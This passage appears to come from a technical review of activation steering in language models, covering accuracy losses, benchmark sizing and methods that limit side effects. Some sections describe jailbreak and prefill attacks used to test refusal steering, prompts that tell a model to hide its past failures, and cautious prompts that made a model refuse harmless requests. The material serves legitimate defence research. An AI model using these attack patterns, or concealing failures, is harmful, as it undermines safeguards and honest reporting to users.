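The rule requires evidence that the loss is small, and a test with too few questions may not provide it even if the true loss is zero. Suppose steering breaks 5% of all answers and fixes another 5%, so that true accuracy doesn't change. With n questions, the standard error of the measured change is about √(0.10/n). For 1,500 questions this is 0.8 points, which puts the lower bound about 1.6 points below the measured change. The vector would then pass a 1-point limit on the loss only if measured accuracy rose by about 0.6 points or more.

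The next table shows how often a vector with no true effect on accuracy would pass on three independent benchmarks of 1,500 questions each.

| Answers that flip | Passes a 1-point budget | Passes a 3-point budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | almost always |
| 10% | 1% | 88% |

In Raj's held-out test, 9 of 24 settings (38%) kept their accuracy under a 1-point limit, and 44 of 55 (80%) did under a 3-point limit. A vector that flips 10% of answers, with no measured change in accuracy, would need about 3,800 questions per benchmark to pass the 1-point limit but only about 430 to pass the 3-point limit. Sample size alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the two rates, and Raj warns that the low rate at 1 point may partly reflect cautious bounds.

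Conversely, a limit on net accuracy loss can still allow many correct answers to become wrong. Liu's mode-specific vector broke one in six correct answers on medical questions, but its fixes and breaks nearly cancelled. The lower bound on its net accuracy change was about −2.8 points, so it would have met a 3-point limit.

### Does the direction of the vector matter?

Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vectors, 20 of each. The first were random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. For the second, Raj rebuilt the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within each pair of examples. The third were random vectors scaled to disturb the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vector did.

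All three controls had average effects close to zero, compared with 12.4 points for the steering vectors. The third control is the most useful here because it holds one form of disruption constant. With that disruption equal, only the learned direction produced the intended effect, not the random ones. The comparison doesn't cover accuracy, so it doesn't show whether random vectors would have changed as many correct answers to wrong ones.

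The steering vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in about 96% of settings when the controls were random vectors, 84% when they were vectors matched on disruption, and 72.5% when they were vectors made from shuffled labels. The shuffled-label vectors are probably harder to beat because they are made from differences between the same examples, so some will happen to point partly along the original direction.

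Raj also tested whether the similarity of two vectors predicts how steering with one affects the other's behaviour. With η fixed at 0.20, Raj steered towards each behaviour at seven depths and measured the other six, for a total of 1,176 measurements. The cosine similarity of two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one on the other's behaviour. This correlation is weak but very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is close to what Ong and colleagues found with other behaviours. When signs were ignored, the correlation fell to 0.04. Similarity therefore weakly predicted whether another behaviour would go up or down, but was almost no help in predicting by how much.

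Depth mattered more, with an average effect on other behaviours of about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model and between 0.6 and 1.6 at the other six depths. Most of the layers Raj chose for the strongest intended effect in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral are at or very near that 42% depth. The best depth for changing one behaviour may therefore also be where steering most easily disturbs others.

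### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average. Only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically supported, because the test had just 64 questions. If steering flips a fifth of the answers, the 95% interval for 64 questions is about ±11 points, so a 10-point drop in a single setting would often be indistinguishable from chance. The average is more reliable, but every setting was tested on the same 64 questions, so any peculiarity of those questions affects all the results.

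Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and it rose more under relatively stronger steering (rank correlation 0.82). The loss on GSM8K was less closely correlated with relative steering strength (0.57).

GSM8K requires a written solution, which may be why it suffered more than the protected benchmarks. Bhandari and Wade found the opposite when they tried to measure damage with MMLU. In their version, the answer comes from a single pass through the model, so steering at the last position acts only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all positions, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K for their main results. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a similar contrast, in which a competing method at its best settings reduced MMLU outputs to fragments of web addresses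 when steering covered all tokens. An MMLU score under steering is hard to interpret without knowing which positions were steered.

Steering also made some free-written responses run too long. Raj gave each model 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and collected three responses to every prompt, one steered towards the behaviour, one steered away from it and one unsteered. In 12 of these 288 triplets (4%), at least one response did not finish within 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from two steering settings of Llama 3.1. Steering away from refusal produced 7 unfinished responses in 24, and steering towards hallucination produced 5 in 24. Both settings had been within the 3-point budget on the selection questions.

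Raj removed the 12 triplets before a judge scored the rest, so the scores exclude the endless responses. In the remaining text, steering changed sycophancy as intended. The average sycophancy score out of 4 was 1.35 with steering away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with steering towards it. The average hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so subtracting the vector to reduce invented facts seems to have slightly increased them. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

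### Feature steering at a single strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. It takes a user's description of a behaviour, picks several sparse autoencoder features and sets their values. Sprejer and colleagues asked for 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, concise or misleading, while the model reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another language model scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

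| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, neither | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, steered | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, neither | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, steered | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

The abstract compares steering with prompting and reports accuracy losses of about 20 and 13 points. Compared with the unsteered models, the losses are 17.8 and 12.1 points. These losses include malformed outputs, because responses without a valid answer tag counted as wrong, and the results don't separate them from readable wrong answers. Coherence and accuracy were only moderately correlated (0.30). Responses with a coherence score near 1 were right 30 to 35% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

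The averages combine very different cases. The unsteered models already scored 4.9 for sounding professional, so steering could add almost nothing. Behaviours that were absent without steering, such as humour, typically scored between 4 and 5 with it, but the smaller model's accuracy fell to 32.2% when it was steered towards humour, compared with 60.8% when it was steered to be concise. A user who wants a behaviour the model doesn't already show should therefore expect a larger effect and a larger drop in accuracy than the averages in the table.

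Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength, so their results show what a user of the tool would have got, but not how much of the effect a weaker setting would have kept. The smaller loss in the larger model may mean that it is more robust, or that the default strength was lower relative to its activations. The gap between these losses and Raj's doesn't show that feature steering is worse than contrastive vectors, because only Raj searched for strengths that did little damage.

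### Comparing the cost at an equal effect

One can also turn the question round, fix the size of the effect and compare the damage. Bhandari and Wade did this to find out whether compressing a model's weights makes steering more harmful. They looked for the strength α* that reached a set fraction of the largest effect, usually half, and defined the cost as

cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at α*

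Steering with vectors that made text more positive or negative lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 to 5 points in three uncompressed models. The method was somewhat biased towards small drops, because it moved to a smaller fraction of the intended effect whenever the drop reached 10 points.

The approach broke down when Bhandari and Wade steered the length of the reasoning. At high strengths every response failed, and the program recorded a typical length of zero. Because zero was further from the normal length than any real effect, the program treated total collapse as the largest effect and set the strength for "half the effect" at the edge of collapse. The average damage was 8 points where fewer than 5% of responses near α* failed, and 53 points where at least 30% did. They mostly fixed this by excluding strengths with more than 10% failures when they calculated the effect. The estimated damage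 in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral 7B was then 0.6 to 2.3 points, although some of these estimates rest on interpolation between distant strengths.

### What a single combined score hides

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. To choose a strength for each method, they scored every response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the target concept (C), how relevant it was to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). They combined the three in a harmonic mean:

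overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A fluent response that answers the question but only partly expresses the concept (C = 1, I = 2, F = 2) gets the same score, 1.5, as one that fully expresses the concept but barely answers the question (C = 2, I = 1, F = 2). Most users would not consider these equally good. The score also ignores whether the answer is correct.

Yang and colleagues scored side effects as the average loss on eleven measures, including MMLU, mathematics, social bias and responses to harmful requests. One of the strongest trained methods raised concept expression by 1.30 points in the larger model with an average loss of 0.12. That could mean a loss of 12 points on every measure, or of 66 points on two and none on the other nine. Changes can also cancel, because a model that refuses more often does better on harmful requests and worse on harmless ones, which may leave the average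 unchanged. One of the bias measures leaves out "unknown" answers, which allows the misleading improvement described in *Beyond Bias Scores*.

Yang and colleagues also report the individual measures, and the ranking of the methods depends on the measure. They mainly conclude that no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without a larger average loss. The simple difference-of-means vector did poorly even on the three basic scores. At its best overall setting in the smaller model, it gained 0.31 points in concept expression but lost 0.27 in relevance and 0.26 in fluency. The prompt gained 0.96 in concept expression and lost 0.11 in relevance and 0.01 in fluency.

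In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) test the intended effect, general ability and robustness to prompt changes separately instead of combining them into one score, so a strong effect can't compensate for lost accuracy. But they choose the steering strength for its effect alone, before they look at accuracy, so a method may fail the ability test at a strength that a careful user would never have picked. Raj's rule doesn't have that problem. The robustness test shows whether the effect survives changes to the prompt, which an accuracy budget doesn't measure. For example, a vector for hallucination in Llama 2 7B raised the score for the target behaviour from 0.59 to 0.78 on ordinary prompts, but the steered score dropped to 0.67 when the prompt also gave the model a role to play.

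### Does a good setting carry over to other models?

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Its results help show whether steering has the intended effect in the first place. They provide no direct evidence about broken answers, because the study did not use contrastive vectors or measure side effects.

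Two of Da Silva and colleagues' three methods compress worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector, so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. Function vectors are built from the outputs of selected attention heads and added to the activations, while task vectors replace the activations at one layer. Da Silva and colleagues counted how many combinations of model and task reached at least 90% of the accuracy the model had with five examples in its prompt. Function vectors reached that threshold in 20% of combinations with default settings and in 52% after a search over layers, heads and strengths. Task vectors reached it in 35%. These figures are generous because they use the best setting found for each combination.

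The third method, DoLa, favours factual answers by comparing the last layer's next-token probabilities with those of an earlier layer, without changing any activations. It clearly helped the original Llama 7B, one of the models used in the paper that introduced DoLa, but did little or nothing for most of the others. It lowered Qwen 2 72B's score on one measure of truthfulness from 0.63 to 0.46.

Da Silva and colleagues compared architectures and, in one model, stages of training, but found no explanation for the variation. Until there is one, a steering strength that keeps damage within the limit in one model is only a starting point for finding a suitable strength in another.

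### What should a steering paper report?

The 2024 blog post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* criticised existing steering research for ignoring damage or using measures that understated it. It recommended that researchers report losses in performance, for example on very small versions of popular benchmarks, and measure changes in perplexity on high-quality text. It also asked for shared benchmarks, more tests on open-ended answers and conversations, and examples where a method fails.

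The advice to report damage has held up better than the suggested measurements. A small benchmark can detect a very large loss, but it is too imprecise to show that a loss is small. With 100 questions and 10% of answers flipping, the 95% interval is about ±6 points, which is wider than any of Raj's budgets. Izawa and colleagues later found that perplexity was only loosely related to the collapse of steered text.

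Reporting has improved since then. Raj reports held-out results, relative strengths and the number of endless responses, and Yang and colleagues show full curves of effect against damage. But both, like Sprejer and colleagues, measure lost ability mainly as a change in average accuracy. Each study could also count how many answers steering fixed and how many it broke without running the model again, because it already has the steered and unsteered answers to the same questions.

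## Which changes to the method reduce the side effects?

Steering usually does less damage when it leaves alone whatever doesn't need changing, such as answers that are probably right, tokens that already show the wanted behaviour, or parts of the activations unrelated to that behaviour. Nearly all tests of these refinements use average scores for knowledge and fluency, so it is mostly unknown how many correct answers they save. An exception is a study of clinical records, in which a selective method corrected about two wrong answers for every correct one it broke, compared with about one for ordinary steering. However, that method edits the scores of the possible answers, not the activations.

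A change to the method can reduce damage just by weakening the steering. It is an improvement only if it does less damage for the same intended effect, or has more of the intended effect for the same damage. Several published comparisons hold neither the intended effect nor the damage equal.

### Sixteen diagnoses, with every break counted

Sakib and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B hospital discharge summaries and asked whether the patient had a particular disease, such as diabetes, asthma or gout. They asked every question twice, once calling the patient a man and once a woman. Gender made no difference to the right answer for any of the 16 diseases, but the model changed its answer in 25% of cases.

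Their method uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to show which answer the model favours at that point. The margin is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". If an early layer and the last layer favour the same answer and the margin has clearly grown in between, the method pushes the model further towards that answer. If both favour "Yes" but the margin has hardly grown, it pushes towards "No". It leaves all other predictions unchanged. The push changes the final margin from m to

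m′ = m + 2αe

where e is the early margin, with its sign reversed when the method pushes against it.

Sakib and colleagues also tested three prompts and two activation steering methods, contrastive activation addition and FairSteer. FairSteer adds a vector only when a probe detects bias. Both steering methods need training examples, so the researchers set aside 30% of the documents for training and tested the methods on the rest.

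| Method | Documents | Fix rate | Break rate | Fixes minus breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective correction | All | 17.7% | 1.3% | +201 |
| Prompt: rely on clinical findings | All | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Prompt: be objective | All | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Prompt: reason step by step | All | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |
| Selective correction | 70% | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 70% | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
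| FairSteer | 70% | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |

Based on these rates, the model was initially right about 87% of the time, so a one-point increase in the break rate offsets an increase of nearly seven points in the fix rate. The selective method's net gain of 201 correct answers raised accuracy by only about 1.2 points.

Contrastive activation addition has the lowest break rate, but it hardly changed any answers. Its rates imply about 30 fixes and 30 breaks among some 12,000 predictions, and a method that did nothing would have a break rate of zero. The comparisons with FairSteer and the prompt to rely on clinical findings are more informative, because the selective method fixed more answers than either and broke fewer. The prompt asking for objectivity fixed more answers than the selective method but broke more. At a higher strength (α = 0.75), the selective method fixed 24.5% of errors and broke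 2.5% of correct answers, which is better than that prompt on both counts.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because Sakib and colleagues picked the best settings for the two steering methods on the test documents, which favours those methods. However, both methods learn from counterfactual pairs, which target a known bias rather than errors in general. The very high break rate of step-by-step reasoning may include many unreadable responses, which the study counts as wrong and doesn't report separately.

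Applying the correction selectively reduces the side effects. When Sakib and colleagues applied it to every document, the share of correct "Yes" answers it broke rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. But the selective method still did more harm than good for five of the 16 diseases. For venous insufficiency, it fixed 4.0% of errors and broke 5.4% of correct answers, so a hospital interested only in that disease would do better without it.

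The study also measured how often answers changed with the patient's gender, which is close to a test of hint-following. The share that changed fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but rose for two diseases. Gender is an irrelevant detail rather than a hint towards a particular answer, so this doesn't show how the method would affect answers when the professor suggests one.

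The method broke even fewer correct answers in Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B (0.2% in each). However, it needs a fixed list of possible answers, and the ones tested were one word long. There is no obvious way to use it to protect a long chain of thought.

### Steering only when a detector fires

In safety work, the detector usually flags suspicious prompts. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. They tried two detectors, a probe on the model's activations and a separate model, Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard flagged 70% of the prompts in their jailbreak test and none in MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 ordinary conversations. The probe flagged 67% of the jailbreak test but also 20% of MT-Bench.

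Steering only the flagged prompts preserved much more general ability than steering every prompt, but the model resisted slightly fewer attacks. With Llama Guard as the detector, the MT-Bench score could not fall, because no MT-Bench prompt triggered steering. A benchmark of ordinary questions mainly measures a detector's false alarms, so it can't show what the vector does to an answer when the detector fires.

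In Li and Li's tool-calling experiments, a router kept most of Phi-3.5-mini's correct decisions from being steered, but steering made more than half of the remaining correct decisions wrong.

### Steering only up to a target value

A method can also adjust the amount of steering at each token as needed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares two such methods with uniform steering in Llama 3.3 70B. The system prompt told the model either to conceal its past failures or to be dismissive towards distressed users, and steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion.

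A linear classifier provides a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary b between good and bad activations. The position of a token's activation h along that direction is ρ = h · v̂. The three interventions are

uniform: h′ = h + αv

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, only if ρ < b

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(b − ρ)v̂, only if ρ < b

Uniform steering moves every token by the same amount. Target steering moves each token below the boundary to the same value s. Mirror steering moves each token below the boundary by an amount that increases with its distance from the boundary. At α = 1, mirror steering moves a token from one unit below the boundary to one unit above it.

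The next table shows the selected setting for each method. The honesty, compassion and coherence scores run from 0 to 100, and the MMLU columns give the change in percentage points.

| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
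| Bad prompt, uniform | 75 | 89 | −13 | 78 | 87 | −7 |
| Bad prompt, target | 77 | 87 | −16 | 75 | 91 | −4 |
| Bad prompt, mirror | 62 | 89 | −3 | 71 | 95 | 0 |

Mirror steering reduced MMLU accuracy the least but also had the weakest steering effect, so the table alone doesn't show that it is the better method. Uniform and target steering are easier to compare because their steering effects are similar. Target steering reduced coherence and accuracy less than uniform steering did for compassion, but slightly more for honesty.

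The honesty result shows the effect of a misplaced boundary. Activations on ordinary exam questions already lay near or below it, so target steering treated them as dishonest and moved them all the way to s, which the chosen setting placed 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. Mirror steering barely moves a token that is only just below the boundary, which probably explains its smaller loss.

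In Qwen3.6-27B, mirror steering restored more compassion than uniform steering (78 compared with 71) at the same coherence of 95, but much less honesty (54 compared with 80). Which method has more effect evidently depends on the model and the behaviour.

The paper also tested for repetition, which few studies of these methods do. In ten-turn conversations with Llama steered towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a response rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering but stayed stable under mirror steering. In single responses, raising α for uniform steering from the selected 2 to 4 or more increased the average length from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024 tokens, so many of the longer responses were probably cut off.

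Steering fewer tokens can slightly reduce side effects but greatly weaken the intended effect. Applying uniform steering only to the tokens Llama generated, not the prompt, raised coherence from 89 to 91 but lowered honesty from 75 to 38.

### Steering three attention heads

A vector computed from the residual stream may include much that is unrelated to the target. After finding that persona vectors made text collapse, Izawa and colleagues looked for where the persona first enters the stream. They computed a separate difference of means for each attention head and measured how much each one contributed to the layer's overall persona vector. The same three heads stood out for all six personas, in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B.

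They then compared steering those heads with steering in other places, at a range of strengths. To compare the methods at equal coherence, they found the highest persona rating each could achieve at each coherence level from 80 upwards, then averaged those ratings. For making Qwen humorous, steering the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the residual stream scored 29.6 just after the attention heads and 17.8 at the end of the layer.

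In tests that induced and suppressed each of six personas, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were all attempts to induce a safety-related persona. For hallucination, steering the heads scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream just after them scored 56.3. Steering the heads towards harmful personas also sometimes reduced MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did.

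Izawa and colleagues did not count broken answers. The three heads seem to control style, since removing them weakened the personas without reducing coherence or MMLU accuracy. It is doubtful that a few heads control correctness in the same way. Nwadike and colleagues steered attention heads in their small arithmetic model and still broke about as many answers as they fixed. In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, Izawa and colleagues found the style heads spread over several layers, which would make the method harder to apply.

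*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses the same problem by filtering the steering vector instead of moving it. The method keeps only directions that vary with the target concept and suppresses those that other concepts share. It beat the other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, and in multi-turn conversations it matched a system prompt on both expressing the concept and fluency. These results don't measure how many correct answers the method breaks.

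### Steering only some dimensions

A steering vector normally shifts every dimension of the residual stream. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds two tests to decide which dimensions to change. The first runs once, in advance, and keeps a dimension only if its values reliably separate examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. With 700 examples of each, this means an AUROC below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The second runs at every token and allows steering only if the dimension's current value fits the unwanted examples better than the wanted ones, with the values in each set modelled as a bell curve.

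For dimension d, the intervention is

h′_d = h_d + α × g × s_d × p_d × v_d

where s_d and p_d are 1 if the dimension passes the respective test and 0 otherwise. The factor g comes from an existing detector. In CAST it is either 0 or 1, while DSAS lets it take any value in between. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52 | 6.42 |
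| CAST | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| CAST with both tests | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| DSAS | 3.52 | 4.06 |
| DSAS with both tests | 0.48 | 2.32 |

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the methods under the same limits on capability loss. For each method, they reported the steering strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering the probability of the correct MMLU answer by no more than 3%. The lower toxicity therefore doesn't come only from accepting more measured damage. Most of the improvement comes from the test at every token.

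The gains were smaller when the aim was to stop the model from mentioning a concept such as football. With DSAS, the remaining mentions fell from 68% to 53% of the unsteered level in Gemma and from 66% to 59% in Qwen.

The budget covers only Wikipedia text and exam questions, where the detector should mostly stay off, so damage to the continuations that the method steers could go unnoticed. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag a continuation that had turned into harmless repetition. An average probability can't show flipped answers, and the experiments included no hints.

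### Limiting the change in the model's output

Another approach limits how much steering may change the next-token probabilities. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum is over all possible next tokens x, and P and Q are their probabilities under the two conditions. A KL penalty on unrelated text targets side effects directly, since steering isn't supposed to change the model's predictions on that text.

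Stickland and colleagues trained the model rather than the vector, penalising output that differed from the original model's. At most training steps, they steered the model in a random direction and at a random strength while it answered ordinary questions. They left the other steps unsteered to preserve the model's normal behaviour. The training didn't make the model ignore steering altogether, as it could have, probably because the training questions included no jailbreaks.

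They tested the result on written jailbreaks and on prefill attacks, which start the model's answer with the first 50 tokens of a harmful one.

| Model | Written jailbreaks that succeed | Prefill attacks that succeed | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no steering | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original, steered at −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Trained, steered at −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Trained, steered at −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
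| Original, first cautious prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Original, second cautious prompt | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |

At a strength of −0.75, the original and trained models resist both attacks equally well, so their MT-Bench scores can be compared directly. Training recovered 0.5 of the 1.86 points lost to steering, or about a quarter. At −0.5, the trained model seems almost undamaged, but it resists far fewer prefill attacks. The cautious prompts stopped more written jailbreaks than steering did, but they had worse side effects, because the model then refused many harmless requests.

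The judge that scored written jailbreaks was instructed to treat nonsense as harmless, so malformed outputs counted as successful defences. The 44% reduction in jailbreaks reported in the abstract also depends on further fine-tuning. In the main results, the method combined with this fine-tuning lowered the jailbreak success rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of one third.

Stickland and colleagues also ran the closest test of hint-following for any of these methods. They added a randomly chosen suggestion, such as "I think the best option is (A)", to multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, and steered against sycophancy. At the same steering strength, the trained model chose the suggested answer less often than the original model and answered more questions correctly. A system prompt telling the model to ignore suggestions helped less than steering. This is good evidence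 that a method can reduce reliance on a suggestion without lowering accuracy, at least in one 7-billion-parameter model. However, the accuracy is an average, so some correct answers could still have become wrong.

Other methods apply the limit to the text they steer. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries a set of strengths and uses the largest one that keeps the KL divergence below a threshold. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) calculates a maximum strength from 50 questions of the kind it will steer, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) subtracts a KL penalty from the reward for the wanted behaviour. Such a limit restricts intended and unintended changes alike, so it may reduce damage simply by weakening the steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates intended from unintended changes by dividing the intended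 effect by the KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts.

Even on unrelated text, a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that answers stay the same. Suppose a model chooses between two options. If steering changes their probabilities from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the most likely answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If it changes them from 99% and 1% to 90% and 10%, the answer stays the same and the divergence is about 0.07, nearly 90 times as large. A KL limit protects confident answers much better than close ones. The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, so a strict per-token limit can still allow a large change over a long chain of thought.

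Training part of the model can also protect a particular behaviour. *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one component of the steered layer with a version trained to keep the intended effect and preserve other behaviours. With vectors trained only for corrigibility, this reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 42.5% to 14.4% in Gemma-3 4B and from 35.0% to 12.9% in Gemma-3 12B, on datasets not used in training. The tests covered preferences and harmful requests, but did not measure whether correct answers stayed correct.

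### Reading the activations without steering

When no intervention is safe enough, a probe can flag doubtful answers so that the model abstains, as Liu explored in the medical experiments. Abstaining can't make a correct answer wrong, although a false alarm may withhold a correct answer.
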